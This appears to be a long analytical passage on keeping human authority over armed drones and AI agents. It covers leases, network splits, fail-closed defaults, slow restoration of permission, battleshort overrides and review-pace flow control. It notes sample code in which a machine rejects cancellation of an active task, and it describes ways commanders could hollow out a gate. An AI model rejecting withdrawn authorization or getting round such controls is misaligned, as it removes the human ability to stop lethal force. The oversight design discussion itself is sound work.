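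Ordinary clock drift is a small problem over 30 seconds, because a quartz clock that is wrong by 50 parts per million takes more than five hours to gain or lose a second. Deliberate interference is more serious, because many military systems take the time from navigation satellites, and an enemy who jams the radio may also send false satellite signals. Gray and Cheriton offer a way to avoid depending on the time of day. Headquarters can send the lease as a duration, which the drone counts down on an internal timer. The drone should start the timer when it sends its request, not when the answer arrives, so that a slow reply can only shorten the lease.

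Their paper also covers what happens when the issuer fails. A file server that restarts after a crash may have lost its list of leases, but it still has to honour them. The simplest remedy is to store the length of the longest lease it ever grants and, after a restart, wait that long before allowing any changes. The same rule would work for a deputy who takes over from a destroyed headquarters. If no lease lasts longer than 30 seconds, then after waiting 31 seconds she knows that every permission her predecessor gave has ended, even if the records are lost.

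Renewing leases takes regular radio traffic, and an enemy can locate transmitters. In Gray and Cheriton's design for files that many machines use, the server broadcasts a renewal to all of them at regular intervals. To end a lease, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast. If headquarters did this, the drones could listen without transmitting. The major would withdraw permission by having the launcher left out of the next broadcast, and it wouldn't matter which drones had heard the earlier ones. But headquarters would still have to transmit every few seconds, which could reveal its position.

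### What a short lease costs

A shorter lease gives a drone less time to act on a withdrawn permission, but it also makes the drone refuse sooner when the link fails. Suppose headquarters renews the lease every five seconds and the drone stops one second early to allow for clock error. Because the link can fail up to five seconds after the last renewal, the drone would have 24 to 29 seconds left on a 30-second lease, but only 4 to 9 seconds on a 10-second lease.

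| Length of lease | Longest time a withdrawn permission can survive | Time the drone cannot fire in a 20-second break | Time the drone cannot fire in a 45-second break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 11–16 seconds | 36–41 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | None | 16–21 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 120 seconds | None | None |

If the network breaks for 45 seconds every five minutes and targets appear at random times, the 10-second lease blocks about 13% of engagements and the 30-second lease about 6%. The two-minute lease blocks none, but it could let a drone attack the truck two minutes after the major changed her mind. If the breaks last an hour, all three leases block nearly every engagement.

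In the file system Gray and Cheriton studied, a 10-second lease put less than 5% more traffic on the server than a lease that never expired. But they assumed that failures were too rare to affect average performance, and a workstation that loses its lease can request another a moment later. Watling expects continual disruption on the battlefield, so a short lease that works well in an office could keep a weapon out of action for much of a battle.

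The right lease length depends on the target. Refusing an attack because the lease has expired may mean losing the launcher for good, but would only delay an attack on a bridge. A short lease is better justified where the scene can change quickly, such as on a road that civilians use. Headquarters could therefore set the lease length for each target, just as Gray and Cheriton let a server choose a different term for each file.

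### When two groups share one limit

A lease limits how long a permission lasts, but not how many weapons may use it. Suppose the major authorizes a total of four engagements, shared among eight drones. While the drones are in contact, each reports its attacks and all keep the same count. Then the network splits them into two groups of four before any have attacked. Each group still has a valid lease and a count of zero, so each can carry out four attacks. Together they could carry out eight, twice what the major authorized, even though every gate has worked correctly.

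A related problem is that both groups may fire at the launcher if both can see it. At best this wastes a missile, and at worst the second one arrives when people have come to help the wounded. A single-use token doesn't prevent this if both groups have a copy, because each group's register shows the token as unused. Tying each token to a single weapon does prevent it, but then the other drones cannot take over if that one crashes.

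The limit of four attacks holds if headquarters divides it before the split, giving two to each group. Each group's gate blocks a third attack, so the groups cannot carry out more than four between them, however long they are out of contact.

Dividing the budget can leave permissions with the wrong group. If four targets appear near the first group and none near the second, the first group attacks two and has to refuse the others, while the second group's two permissions go unused. If each of the four targets is equally likely to appear near either group, there are 16 equally likely arrangements. In six, two targets appear near each group, and the drones can attack all four. In eight, three targets appear near one group and one near the other, so the drones can attack three. In the remaining two, all four appear near the same group, and the drones can attack only two. The drones can therefore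 attack an average of 3.25 targets, so dividing the budget wastes an average of 0.75 of an engagement.

Giving all four permissions to one group would allow only two attacks on average, though it would be the better choice if headquarters knew where the targets would appear. Dividing the budget further also wastes permissions, and the average falls to about 2.7 attacks when four groups hold one each.

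While the groups are in contact, they can transfer unused permissions. The sender must subtract a permission from its own budget before sending it. If the message then gets lost, the total falls to three. If the receiver could add the permission first, a break between the two steps would raise the total to five. Headquarters also cannot reclaim a share just because its lease has run out. It knows that the isolated group will not attack again, but not how many attacks the group has already made, so it has to count both permissions as used until it hears otherwise.

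A divided budget does not stop both groups from attacking the same truck. To prevent that, headquarters has to assign each target to one group, for example by giving one group everything north of a road. But the truck can cross the road, and if the drones' navigation is slightly wrong, both groups may claim it or neither may. Watling notes that fixed boundaries between units also create weak seams that an enemy can exploit. With good communications, forces can move these boundaries as they fight, but they lose that option when the network splits.

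Command can also split. If the major is on one side of the break and her deputy on the other, each might conclude that the other is dead and start issuing new permissions. Many databases avoid a similar problem by requiring a *quorum*, usually a majority of machines, to agree. With three command posts and a rule that two must agree, at most one side of a split can issue permissions, and no post can issue them if all three lose contact with each other.

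### Refusing everything and carrying on

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a strict version of the lease for AI agents in regulated work such as healthcare, with cancer drugs for children as the main example. The machine that runs the agent must regularly prove to a remote authority that its protected hardware is running the approved software and the current policy, a process called *attestation*. Each attestation takes at least a fifth of a second, so the machine does it once per period, which Sharma sets at 60 seconds for healthcare, and relies on the result until the next one. If more than 60 seconds pass without a new attestation, the system denies every action until contact returns.

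Sharma chooses consistency over availability, reasoning that stopping an agent is better than letting it act on an old policy. But the agent keeps working for up to a minute after the link fails, so it can still act on an old policy during that time. Sharma calculates that a rule change made just after an attestation could take 59 seconds to apply, and in that time 5,000 agents, each making 100 recommendations an hour, would produce about 8,194 recommendations under the old rules. Sharma compares this with the 168 million they would produce during a 14-day manual review, but for a weapon, even one recommendation under old rules is enough to matter.

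The design includes a signed emergency message that forces an immediate check, which would cut the delay to less than a second when the network is working. An attacker who blocks the message keeps the old policy in force until the period ends. Sharma also acknowledges that sustained jamming could force every agent in an area to stop.

Sharma tested the logic with a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of steps in a small model of a system. The checker went through 324 distinct states, some with the network partitioned, and found none in which the system permitted a forbidden action. The model contained only one agent, so it did not cover two groups that share a limit. The design has not yet run on the protected hardware it needs, and Sharma plans to test a partition that outlasts the attestation period.

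"Deny every action" is also too broad a rule for aircraft. A software agent can stop mid-task and do no further harm, but a drone that stops acting crashes. A version of the rule for armed drones would have to deny firing while still letting the drone avoid a collision or return to base.

Anduril's *Principles* asks developers who use Lattice to assume that the network will sometimes be unavailable, an approach it calls "local-first." Anduril's early Sentry towers processed their own images and sorted possible threats on the spot, without an operator. Gokul Subramaniam, a senior engineering executive at Anduril, told Software Engineering Daily that the company's systems have to keep working as communications degrade and the network re-forms, and that they will probably be unable to reach Washington. He contrasted this with Tesla, whose cars can all report back to one headquarters.

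Anduril's documentation for Lattice treats a lost connection as routine. Lattice can send each connected machine a signal at regular intervals, every 30 seconds by default, and Anduril suggests that a machine that misses one can assume the connection has dropped and reconnect. Lattice also uses something like a lease for its map. In a code sample in Anduril's *Operate on tasks*, a drone renews its record every five seconds, and each record expires after a minute. If the renewals stop, the drone disappears from the map, but nothing in the sample makes it stop what it is doing.

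In Anduril's Lattice software, an operator gives a machine a *task*, which *Tasks overview* defines as a deliberate action such as investigating an area. The operator can cancel a task immediately if Lattice has not yet sent it. Once the machine has the task, cancelling becomes a request that the machine's software can accept or reject, and the sample code rejects it if the task is already under way. There may be good reasons for this, since a drone halfway through a landing should probably finish it. But being able to withdraw authorization for an attack would be of very little use if the weapon could reject the withdrawal.

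None of this shows how any weapon connected to Lattice gets permission to fire. The tasks in the sample are visual identification and investigation, and the documentation describes how data and orders travel, not who may authorize force. The two approaches are compatible. A gate that enforces a lease needs only a token and a clock, and both can be on the drone. Local-first software could therefore keep tracking the launcher through a long break in communications while the gate blocked the drone from firing.

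### Authority given before launch

For some missions headquarters expects no contact, so it must give permission before take-off. It might authorize a drone to attack mobile missile launchers inside a certain valley between 02:00 and 02:40, which is a 40-minute lease with no renewals. The gate can check all of the lease's limits without a network, and the major knows that the drone will not begin an attack after 02:40. But if a ceasefire begins at 02:05, she cannot call the drone off. The self-searching missile in Horowitz's example operates on this kind of authority.

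The limits of a preset permission determine how much it leaves to software. If the token specifies one launcher that an officer has seen in a photograph, the drone only has to find it. But if it specifies a type of target, software decides which objects belong to that type, and the officer may never have seen any of them. Limiting the permission to a smaller area and a shorter time reduces what could go wrong, but doesn't change who identifies the target. Whether approving such limits in advance can count as human judgement about each attack is a separate dispute.

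The war in Ukraine has produced a narrower kind of advance permission. An operator usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. The radio link often fails just before impact, because the drone drops below the horizon or comes close to a jammer. Both sides have therefore fielded drones with *terminal guidance*. The operator locks on to a vehicle on the screen, and software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the link fails. Both sides also avoid the partition by flying drones that trail a long optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect.

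In this form of terminal guidance, a person has looked at a particular vehicle and chosen to attack it, usually only seconds before the link fails, and the software completes that attack. A drone that loses its link and then searches for any vehicle that resembles a launcher is selecting a new target. The Pentagon directive's rule on lost communications depends on the same distinction. An observer may not be able to tell the two drones apart, since both fly the last stretch without a link and hit a vehicle.

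Completing an attack after the link is lost carries risks. Nobody can call it off if the soldiers beside the truck raise their hands to surrender. The software may also switch from tracking one vehicle to tracking another when they pass close together. The drone then attacks something nobody chose, even though neither the operator nor the designer intended it to select a target.

The distinction becomes hard to apply when the drone loses sight of the truck. Suppose the truck drives behind some trees at 15 metres a second, and four seconds later the camera picks up a similar truck. The first truck can have travelled at most 60 metres, so the second is probably the same one if it is within 60 metres of where the first disappeared and no other truck was nearby. After 30 seconds, the truck could be anywhere within 450 metres, an area 56 times as large that may contain several similar trucks.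 If the drone attacks one of them because it looks right, it has selected a target, even if its designers describe this differently.

A gate could enforce the difference by limiting how long the software can lose sight of the target, like a lease on the target's identity. If the software loses the truck for more than four seconds, or finds two candidates inside the circle, the gate refuses the strike and the drone breaks off. The drone would then be carrying a live warhead and nobody could contact it, so whoever writes the token also has to specify a safe place for it to come down.

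## What does stopping by default cost in battle, and when should permission return?

If a drone breaks off its attack on an enemy launcher because it has lost contact, the launcher remains free to fire. Commanders could plan for random breaks in communication as they plan for bad weather, but an enemy who knows that a lost link disarms the drones has good reason to jam the link wherever its launchers are. Oktenli takes up this objection in his August 2026 article for Modern War Institute, describing the fear that continuous jamming would create a "sanctuary".

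The means of jamming are common. Lieber Institute's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (2026) observes that countermeasures have spread along with drones in Ukraine and in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. An enemy can also choose when to jam, and jamming whenever one of its launchers is in the open could block far more attacks than random breaks in the connection of the same length.

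### When refusing is the dangerous choice

Holding fire can also cause deaths directly. Suppose twelve attack drones reach a town within a minute, and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each interception. The officer can approve only six, so a system that waits for approval lets the other six through. The Cipher Brief concludes from the war in Ukraine that requiring approval for every interception in a mass drone attack can cause more civilian and military casualties than letting a supervised system fire under predefined rules.

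The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which advises engineers but does not dictate designs, defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable risk in the circumstances. Its example is an armed weapon, which is unsafe during transport but safe for everyone except the enemy when engaging a target.

The harm done by refusing to fire depends heavily on the circumstances. Suppose, as a rough example, that an incoming missile would kill 40 sailors unless it is stopped, and that mistakenly shooting down an airliner would kill 160 people. If *p* is the probability that the approaching object is an airliner rather than a missile, firing would kill 160*p* people on average and refusing would kill 40(1 − *p*). Refusing is better only if *p* is above 20%. For a strike on a bridge, refusing might only delay the attack by an hour,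 so a small doubt is enough to justify it. The law of war does not reduce to this calculation, and nobody on the ship knows *p*, but using the default suited to the bridge strike for missile defense could result in the ship being sunk.

Sharma prefers halting in every case, and *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, by Marcelo Fernandez, calls halting "always preferable" to acting without established authority. Both discuss software agents, where a delay, such as a late bank transfer, is seldom fatal. The ship is a counterexample to both claims when they are applied to weapons.

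The objection is weaker against the authorization gate itself. The officer and the gun are on the same ship, connected by a cable, so jamming the radio does not cut her off from the gun. She lacks time, but she can give permission in advance, as the major does for a drone that will be out of contact. Her token might let the gun fire for the next 20 minutes at anything that enters a certain zone above a certain speed, so even a fail-closed gate would not need her approval for each shot.

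A fault in the gate is harder to handle, because a gate that crashes while a missile is approaching leaves the ship undefended. The designers could install a spare gate, or let the gun operate for a few more minutes on the last valid permission. The second option is fail-open, which may be the right choice for a gun that defends a ship.

Defence against missiles and attacks near civilians therefore need different defaults. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision, but would exclude time-critical defence and let commanders waive the minimum. Five seconds is very little time to examine a target, but the exclusion would avoid delaying a ship's defence against missiles.

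It is safer to choose which default applies before the fight, according to the weapon and its mission, than to let software choose during it. If software chose, the same error could cause it to misidentify an object and switch off the stricter rule that would have caught the mistake. Choosing in advance is easy for a gun bolted to a ship, but harder for a drone that might protect a convoy and hunt launchers on the same flight.

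### What a disarmed weapon can still do

Oktenli answers the jamming objection mainly with what he calls a degraded-mode floor, a set of useful things the weapon can still do after losing permission to attack. A drone might keep navigating, sensing, tracking the truck, changing position or passing on data, or it might return to a designated area. It would lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence had failed.

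This works well for short breaks in the link. If the drone has kept the truck in view, it can ask for permission as soon as the link returns, without searching again. It works less well under continuous jamming, because the drone may have an excellent track but no way to send it to anyone. The floor preserves the drone and its information, but the launcher may fire before the drone has flown out of the jammed area.

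Oktenli also argues that leaving a weapon with full authority when its evidence is poor "simply converts uncertainty into permission". That argument is convincing when the enemy has interfered with the sensors, but less so when it has jammed only the radio. The drone's camera may still clearly show the truck that the major chose a minute ago, and the only missing fact is whether she has changed her mind.

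His article allows for this case. The weapon could still attack some kinds of target if several of its independent sensors agree, but would need fresh confirmation from outside for others. Under such a rule, jamming would no longer protect a launcher in an empty desert but would still protect one parked among houses, which gives the enemy a reason to park there. In the desert, the drone would rely on its own identification of the target.

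The Pentagon guide takes a middle course. After unexpected communications trouble, a weapon should not select and engage new targets on its own, but it may keep its permission to engage targets that a human had already confirmed, provided that permission expires after a suitable time. This is effectively a lease, so jamming disarms the weapon only gradually.

Designers also have to make sure the degraded mode is safe for the particular machine. The Department of Defense guide gives the example of an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat entered its preset "safe" state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. In another example, a drone loses its command link and flies out of range because nobody has programmed a return point.

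### More than one route to the officer

A force can also reduce refusals by giving the drone several ways to reach someone with authority to approve the strike, such as a direct radio, a satellite link and a second drone that relays messages. The officer signs the token, so the gate can check it the same way whichever route it takes.

The benefit of a second route depends on whether the two routes fail independently. Suppose each is down 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down only 1% of the time. But if one shared cause, such as a damaged antenna mast or a jammer that affects both, accounts for eight of the ten percentage points, both are down about 8% of the time, which is little better than having one route. Under the Pentagon guide, designers should minimize such *common-cause failures*, and an enemy trying to cut the link will look for one.

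Extra safety checks reduce availability. The guide recommends at least two independent features, each able to prevent the weapon from firing. If each feature wrongly blocks 1% of valid shots, and they fail independently, together they block almost 2%. An engineer who adds a check to prevent mistaken attacks may need to add another communications route to keep the number of refusals from rising.

A deputy authorized to sign tokens is another form of redundancy, and helps when the major is asleep, busy or dead. But adding radios or deputies does not give the person who answers more time to examine the target.

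### Why permission should return slowly

Oktenli's article is mostly about what happens when conditions improve. A drone has lost its link and its satellite navigation, smoke has obscured its camera, and the software has correctly withdrawn its permission to attack. Then one good position update arrives, or the link returns for a moment. If the software restores permission by simply reversing the rule that withdrew it, full permission returns as soon as one measurement crosses its threshold.

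He calls the result *permission flapping*. The weapon repeatedly gains and loses permission to fire because its evidence hovers around the threshold. The engineering remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using different conditions for switching on and switching off. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 has hysteresis. With a single threshold of 20 degrees, it might turn the heating on and off every few seconds.

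In the example below, the major's token is valid until 14:30, but the gate suspends permission whenever the link is down. One version of the gate restores permission as soon as it detects a signal, while the other requires ten seconds of unbroken contact first.

| Time | What happens | Permission returns with the signal | Permission returns after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10:00 | The link fails | Suspended | Suspended |
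| 14:10:05 | An ambulance stops beside the truck, and the major withdraws permission, but her message cannot get through | Suspended | Suspended |
| 14:10:12 | The link returns | **May fire** | Suspended, count starts |
| 14:10:14 | The link fails | Suspended | Suspended, count resets |
| 14:10:20 | The link returns | **May fire** | Suspended, count starts |
| 14:10:23 | The link fails | Suspended | Suspended, count resets |
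| 14:10:31 | The link returns and holds | **May fire** | Suspended, count starts |
| 14:10:36 | The major's message arrives | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

The first gate allows the drone to fire for a total of ten seconds, all after the major has withdrawn permission. The second never does, but this is partly luck. If her message had needed 15 seconds of steady contact to get through, the second gate would have restored permission at 14:10:41, five seconds before the message arrived. Waiting can confirm that the link is working, but not what the major now wants. Near civilians, the gate should also require a new answer from her.

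Oktenli sums up his rule as "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A single failed condition removes a permission. Restoring it requires valid evidence that persists, independent corroboration, fresh input from an operator, or some combination. He adds that one clean frame should not erase 30 seconds of corrupted evidence. The Pentagon guide has a similar asymmetry. A system should normally verify that it is in a safe state before changing operating mode, but it may skip this step if the new mode is safer.

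A restored permission must still pass the gate's final check that the evidence behind it holds. Oktenli wants reviewers to examine the conditions for permission separately for each kind of action before anyone fields the weapon, because a drone needs different evidence to fly home than to recommend or carry out a strike.

### What robot engineers know about switching back

Robot engineers have studied when to return control in the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simpler, trusted one. The system switches to the trusted controller when danger approaches and switches back later. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to a delivery robot on a pavement about two metres wide. The unproven controller regains control only if its next step would keep the robot in the safe region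 and a minimum *dwell time* has passed since the switch. Without this delay, repeated switching could make the robot unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

Hysteresis can use a safety margin as well as a delay. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the main controller resumes control only after the system is inside the safe boundary by a ratio the designers choose. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) replaces the condition "risk OK" with "risk OK for T seconds" and proves that the design's earlier guarantee still holds.

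But mistakes in switching back matter more for a weapon. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) hands control back by a rule of thumb, on the grounds that the rule does not affect safety. If the unproven controller returns too early, the monitor can take control away again before it does harm. If a weapon regains permission for two seconds and launches a missile, suspending permission again does not undo the launch.

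The same work warns that a very cautious rule can leave the fallback controller in charge for longer than anyone wants. In the ambulance example, had the major not withdrawn permission, the first gate would have blocked the drone for 26 seconds and the second for 41. Each brief interruption also restarts the second gate's count, so an enemy could keep the weapon disarmed with occasional interference almost as effectively as with continuous jamming. Oktenli points out that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate, though he raises this as a danger of restoring permission too quickly rather than too slowly.

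One compromise is to require ten good seconds out of the last twelve, so that a short dropout does not restart the count. Jäger and colleagues describe a related idea, *average dwell time*, which permits some quick switches as long as the average interval between them is long enough. Another compromise is to let a fresh, signed answer from the major end the wait early, since her answer is better evidence than ten seconds of silence on a working link.

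Oktenli expects short-range defence against a mass attack to need a different recovery rule from a loitering munition near civilians, and does not propose one number for all weapons. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres during a ten-second wait. A ship's gun might instead regain permission as soon as a second sensor confirms the track.

The evidence that slow recovery improves behaviour comes from simulation. Oktenli reports 350 runs of a design that combines graded authority with hysteresis and a waiting period for upward changes. It took unsafe actions 3.4% of the time, compared with 42.3% for a single threshold and 18.7% for Simplex switching. He gives no separate result for the recovery rule, so its share of the improvement is unknown. In the trials he proposes with a small rover, an unsafe action is a command that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the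 current level of authority, which is very different from attacking the wrong truck.

### A third outcome: halt

A gate may refuse because the major has said no, or because it cannot determine her answer. The drone holds its fire in both cases, but what it should do next depends on the reason. Fernandez separates the two cases by defining three outcomes. The system executes if it can establish that it is authorized, denies if it can establish that it is not, and halts if it cannot establish either.

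To establish authority, the system must be able to observe every fact the decision depends on, with uncertainty below a set limit. It must also have resolved anything those facts depend on, and the facts must be consistent with each other. Fernandez's example is a financial transaction that depends on the account's status, a transaction limit and a risk indicator, with an uncertainty limit of 0.2. If all three are in order and the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.1, the system executes the transaction. If the amount exceeds the transaction limit, the system denies it. If the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.35, the system halts because it cannot determine whether the transaction is allowed.

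A halt starts a recovery loop in which the system identifies the missing facts, tries to obtain them or reduces the scope of the action, and then works out its authority again from the beginning. A denial would end the drone's attack, but after a halt the drone would keep tracking the truck and the system would try to reach the major. The system also logs every halt with its reason, so a commander could later see how many refusals came from officers and how many from jamming.

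Fernandez proves that the system will eventually leave the halt state if the missing facts become observable, the checks finish in finite time and conditions stay stable long enough to complete them. An enemy can keep the facts hidden and conditions unstable. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* acknowledges that a system may remain halted indefinitely or oscillate between halting and executing, and that there may be no stable period when there is an adversary.

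Fernandez's sample code poses a further problem for weapons because it keeps a halted action pending and carries it out the first time all the checks pass. The checks use current information, which is better than trusting an old token, but the code has no waiting period. A strike that the drone halted at 14:10 could therefore go ahead as soon as the link returned, even if the link lasted only two seconds. Oktenli's rule would fill this gap. For lethal force, it would also be sensible to cancel the pending command, so that the drone has to propose the strike again.

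The Pentagon guide considers a similar case, in which a drone with live weapons loses its link just after receiving an order to fire. If contact returns, the guide says, the drone and its weapons should default to "the planned or expected state". This leaves designers to decide whether the old order to fire is still part of the plan. The guide also suggests limiting how long undelivered messages remain valid, which would keep an order that arrives minutes late from taking effect.

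### Battleshort

Armed forces have long overridden safety devices that might shut down equipment during a fight. A setting that does this is called *battleshort*, after the practice of shorting out fuses before combat. On a warship, the crew might replace the fuses for the motors that aim the guns with copper bars, because a burnt-out motor is less dangerous than a gun that stops during an attack.

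Modern battleshort switches are more selective. The US Army manual *TM 9-6115-669-13&P* covers a generator that powers a radar system. In battleshort, the generator keeps running despite faults in oil pressure, temperature, voltage or battery charging, but an overload or the wrong frequency still shuts it down. Signals from the radar system normally turn battleshort on, and the manual tells operators to use the switch by hand only for short periods. The generator in *TM 9-6115-730-10* has its switch under a cover, and the switch must be off before the engine will start. A training text, *BATTLE SHORT MODE OF OPERATION*, describes a similar switch that keeps a computer running when it overheats.

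These overrides mostly put the force's own equipment at risk. An officer who bypasses an authorization gate endangers the people beside the truck, so battleshort is a poor argument for allowing the bypass, though it is a good reason to expect one. If a gate blocks several strikes that soldiers believe would have saved their friends, somebody will look for the equivalent of a copper bar. A commander could get around the gate without tampering with the hardware, by signing tokens for whole districts or setting leases that last all day. The gate would still work as designed but would block almost nothing.

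Designers can anticipate this by building in a limited override. For example, a named commander might be able to suspend the requirement for a live link or a second approval for ten minutes, while the gate continued to check the signature, the area and the expiry time. The override would be a signed token, and every mission would start with it off, as the generator does. The gate would log the override so that investigators could count how many strikes had used it. If most had, the override would be the weapon's normal operating rule, regardless of its written specification.

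## Can flow control hold targeting to a pace people can review?

An authorization gate can make every strike wait for an officer's approval, but it can't ensure the officer has time to examine the target. If software proposes targets faster than people can review them, either the proposals wait or the reviews get shorter. Flow control is meant to prevent both by limiting how fast proposals reach the reviewers.

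Suppose targeting software nominates 60 targets an hour to five reviewers, who each need ten minutes per target. Together they can review 30 an hour, so the queue grows by 30 an hour. After four hours, 120 nominations are waiting. If the reviewers take them in order, a truck nominated then will wait another four hours before anyone looks at it.

A commander could easily underestimate this delay. After four hours, the reviewers have only reached nominations from the end of the second hour. The nominations they have reviewed waited one hour on average and two hours at most. A commander who saw only that average would not know that a new nomination would wait four hours.

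### Little's law

Little's law, *L* = λ*W*, relates the length of a queue to the time items spend in it. *L* is the average number of items in the queue, λ (lambda) is their average arrival rate, and *W* is their average wait. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a short proof for any fixed period. If *N* nominations spend a combined *A* hours in the queue during a period of *T* hours, the average queue length is *A*/*T*, the arrival rate is *N*/*T*, and the average wait is *A*/*N*. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average wait gives *A*/*T*, the average queue length.

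A commander who knows any two of the arrival rate, the average queue length and the average wait can work out the third. If 30 nominations an hour join the queue and they should wait no more than 20 minutes on average, the queue must average no more than ten. If the queue stays at 40, the average wait is 80 minutes, and a launcher that stays in the open for half an hour will usually be gone before anyone reviews its nomination.

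### Five ways to control the flow

A *bounded queue*, one of several standard ways software engineers handle overload, has a maximum length. If the queue holds ten nominations and the team clears 30 an hour, no nomination in it waits more than about 20 minutes. The designers still have to decide what happens to nominations that arrive when the queue is full.

Flow control could do this through *backpressure*, which makes the sender slow down when the receiver is full. Amazon Web Services' *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020) describes preventing overload by letting the smaller of two connected services control the pace. In targeting, the reviewers would take the role of the smaller service, so the software would send a nomination only when a reviewer was ready for one.

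Backpressure can slow the software, but the enemy's trucks keep moving. If the software keeps finding targets and stores them in its own memory, the queue has only moved to where reviewers can't see it. The pause is more useful if the software uses it to merge duplicate nominations and replace old images with new ones.

A *rate limit* caps the number of nominations in a given period. A limit of 30 an hour matches the team's capacity, but if all 30 arrive in the first minute, the last five wait 50 minutes for review. A limit of five every ten minutes prevents that wait. The limit also has to change when capacity does. In *Autoscaling Won't Save You from Overload*, cspinetta warns programmers that a fixed limit may stop protecting a system that has slowed down. If difficult cases take 15 minutes each, five reviewers can handle only 20 an hour, and a limit of 30 lets the queue grow by ten an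 hour.

The number of nominations is a crude measure of reviewers' work, because a launcher alone in the desert takes less time to review than one parked among houses. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, addresses this problem in patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI has made long submissions easy to write. He multiplies the number of submissions by the reviewer time each one needs, and requires the result to stay within the time available. The five targeting reviewers have 300 minutes between them each hour, half of what 60 ten-minute reviews would take. That is enough for 75 four-minute reviews of isolated vehicles, or 15 twenty-minute reviews of vehicles near homes.

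Naito would estimate the work of a review from features a computer can count, such as the number of pages and claims in a patent application. For a target, these might be the number of buildings nearby and the age of the newest image. He presents his score as a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it measures reviewers' effort accurately.

*Expiry* removes a proposal after a set time. In *Backpressure, Load, and Cascading Failure*, jepemo gives the example of a report that is still valuable two seconds after someone requests it but may mislead its reader after half an hour. As with a lease, the right limit depends on the target, perhaps days for a bridge and five minutes for a truck with its engine running. The limit should be counted from when the evidence was collected, not from when the software made the proposal. Otherwise a one-minute-old proposal can rest on a photograph from last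 year. Out-of-date intelligence reportedly led to the strike that killed at least 175 people at an Iranian school on the first day of the 2026 war, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026).

The last method is *load shedding*, which AWS defines as sacrificing enough traffic to keep a system partly available during an overload. A targeting system that used it would discard some proposed targets so that people could fully review the rest.

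Without such controls, one overload can lead to others. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes how one overloaded copy of a service fails, which increases the load on the remaining copies and makes them more likely to fail too. Something similar can happen to reviewers. If five reviewers share 60 nominations an hour, each gets 12, but when one leaves to sleep, the other four get 15 each. The software can add to the load by nominating the same truck again each time its proposal expires, so designers should also limit repeat nominations.

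### Which remedies preserve review?

With 60 nominations an hour and time to review 30, the force has five ways to close the gap.

| Remedy | Reviewers | Time per review | Result each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the software | 5 | 10 minutes | 30 reviewed, and the software proposes no others |
| Drop proposals | 5 | 10 minutes | 30 reviewed, 30 discarded |
| Add reviewers | 10 | 10 minutes | 60 reviewed |
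| Shorten reviews | 5 | 5 minutes | 60 reviewed in half the time each |
| Approve the excess automatically | 5 | 10 minutes | 30 reviewed, 30 approved unseen |

Slowing the software, dropping proposals and adding reviewers all preserve the ten-minute review. Automatic approval abandons review for half of the targets.

Adding reviewers is the only remedy that preserves the review without giving up any targets, but the new reviewers need training and the software can speed up again. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity stays fixed, doubling capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. His argument assumes that nobody controls the number of submissions, as at a patent office, where anyone may apply. An armed force is in a better position because it can reduce its own software's output.

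Shortening reviews is harder to judge because its effect depends on what the reviewers stop doing. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If a ten-minute review were divided the same way, it would contain 18 seconds of analysis. Software that collected the data instantly would let reviewers spend the whole ten minutes analysing the target. It would also let five reviewers approve or reject 1,000 targets an hour, with the same 18 seconds of analysis per target. In both cases, the force could truthfully say that the software had not reduced the time people spent analysing each target.

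Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. With less time, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Targeting staff differ from patent examiners in many ways, but the finding is a reason to doubt that they will err on the side of refusal when hurried.

The number of wrong strikes can grow faster than the pace of review. Suppose 5% of nominations are wrong and a ten-minute review catches 80% of the errors. At 30 reviews an hour, an average of 0.3 wrong targets get through each hour. If reviewers handle 60 an hour and catch only 60% of the errors, 1.2 get through, four times as many.

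Staff therefore need to know how fast they can work before they start missing errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)*, a framework for organisations that use AI agents, proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Managers would track how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule the software and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeded the maximum, the system would have to add a delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The number of planted errors caught is the best of these measures, since a reviewer can keep a target on the screen for ten minutes without examining it. *The Controllability Trap (2026)* proposes a related cap for military AI agents, which limits how many irreversible consequences may accumulate before a human must renew permission.

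### What should happen when time runs out

If a nomination reaches its time limit before anyone has reviewed it, the software should discard it. Approving it automatically would turn a consent system into a veto system just when reviewers are too busy to object.

Suppose each of the 60 hourly nominations has a 20-minute limit. After about 40 minutes, half of them start running out of time. If the software discards these, the force loses up to 30 possible targets an hour. If it approves them, at least half of the approved strikes have had no human review. An enemy could raise that share by putting out decoys. At 120 nominations an hour, at least three quarters of the approvals would be unreviewed. If the software discarded expired nominations instead, the decoys would crowd out real targets. That is a serious military disadvantage, but it doesn't lead the force to attack something nobody has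 examined.

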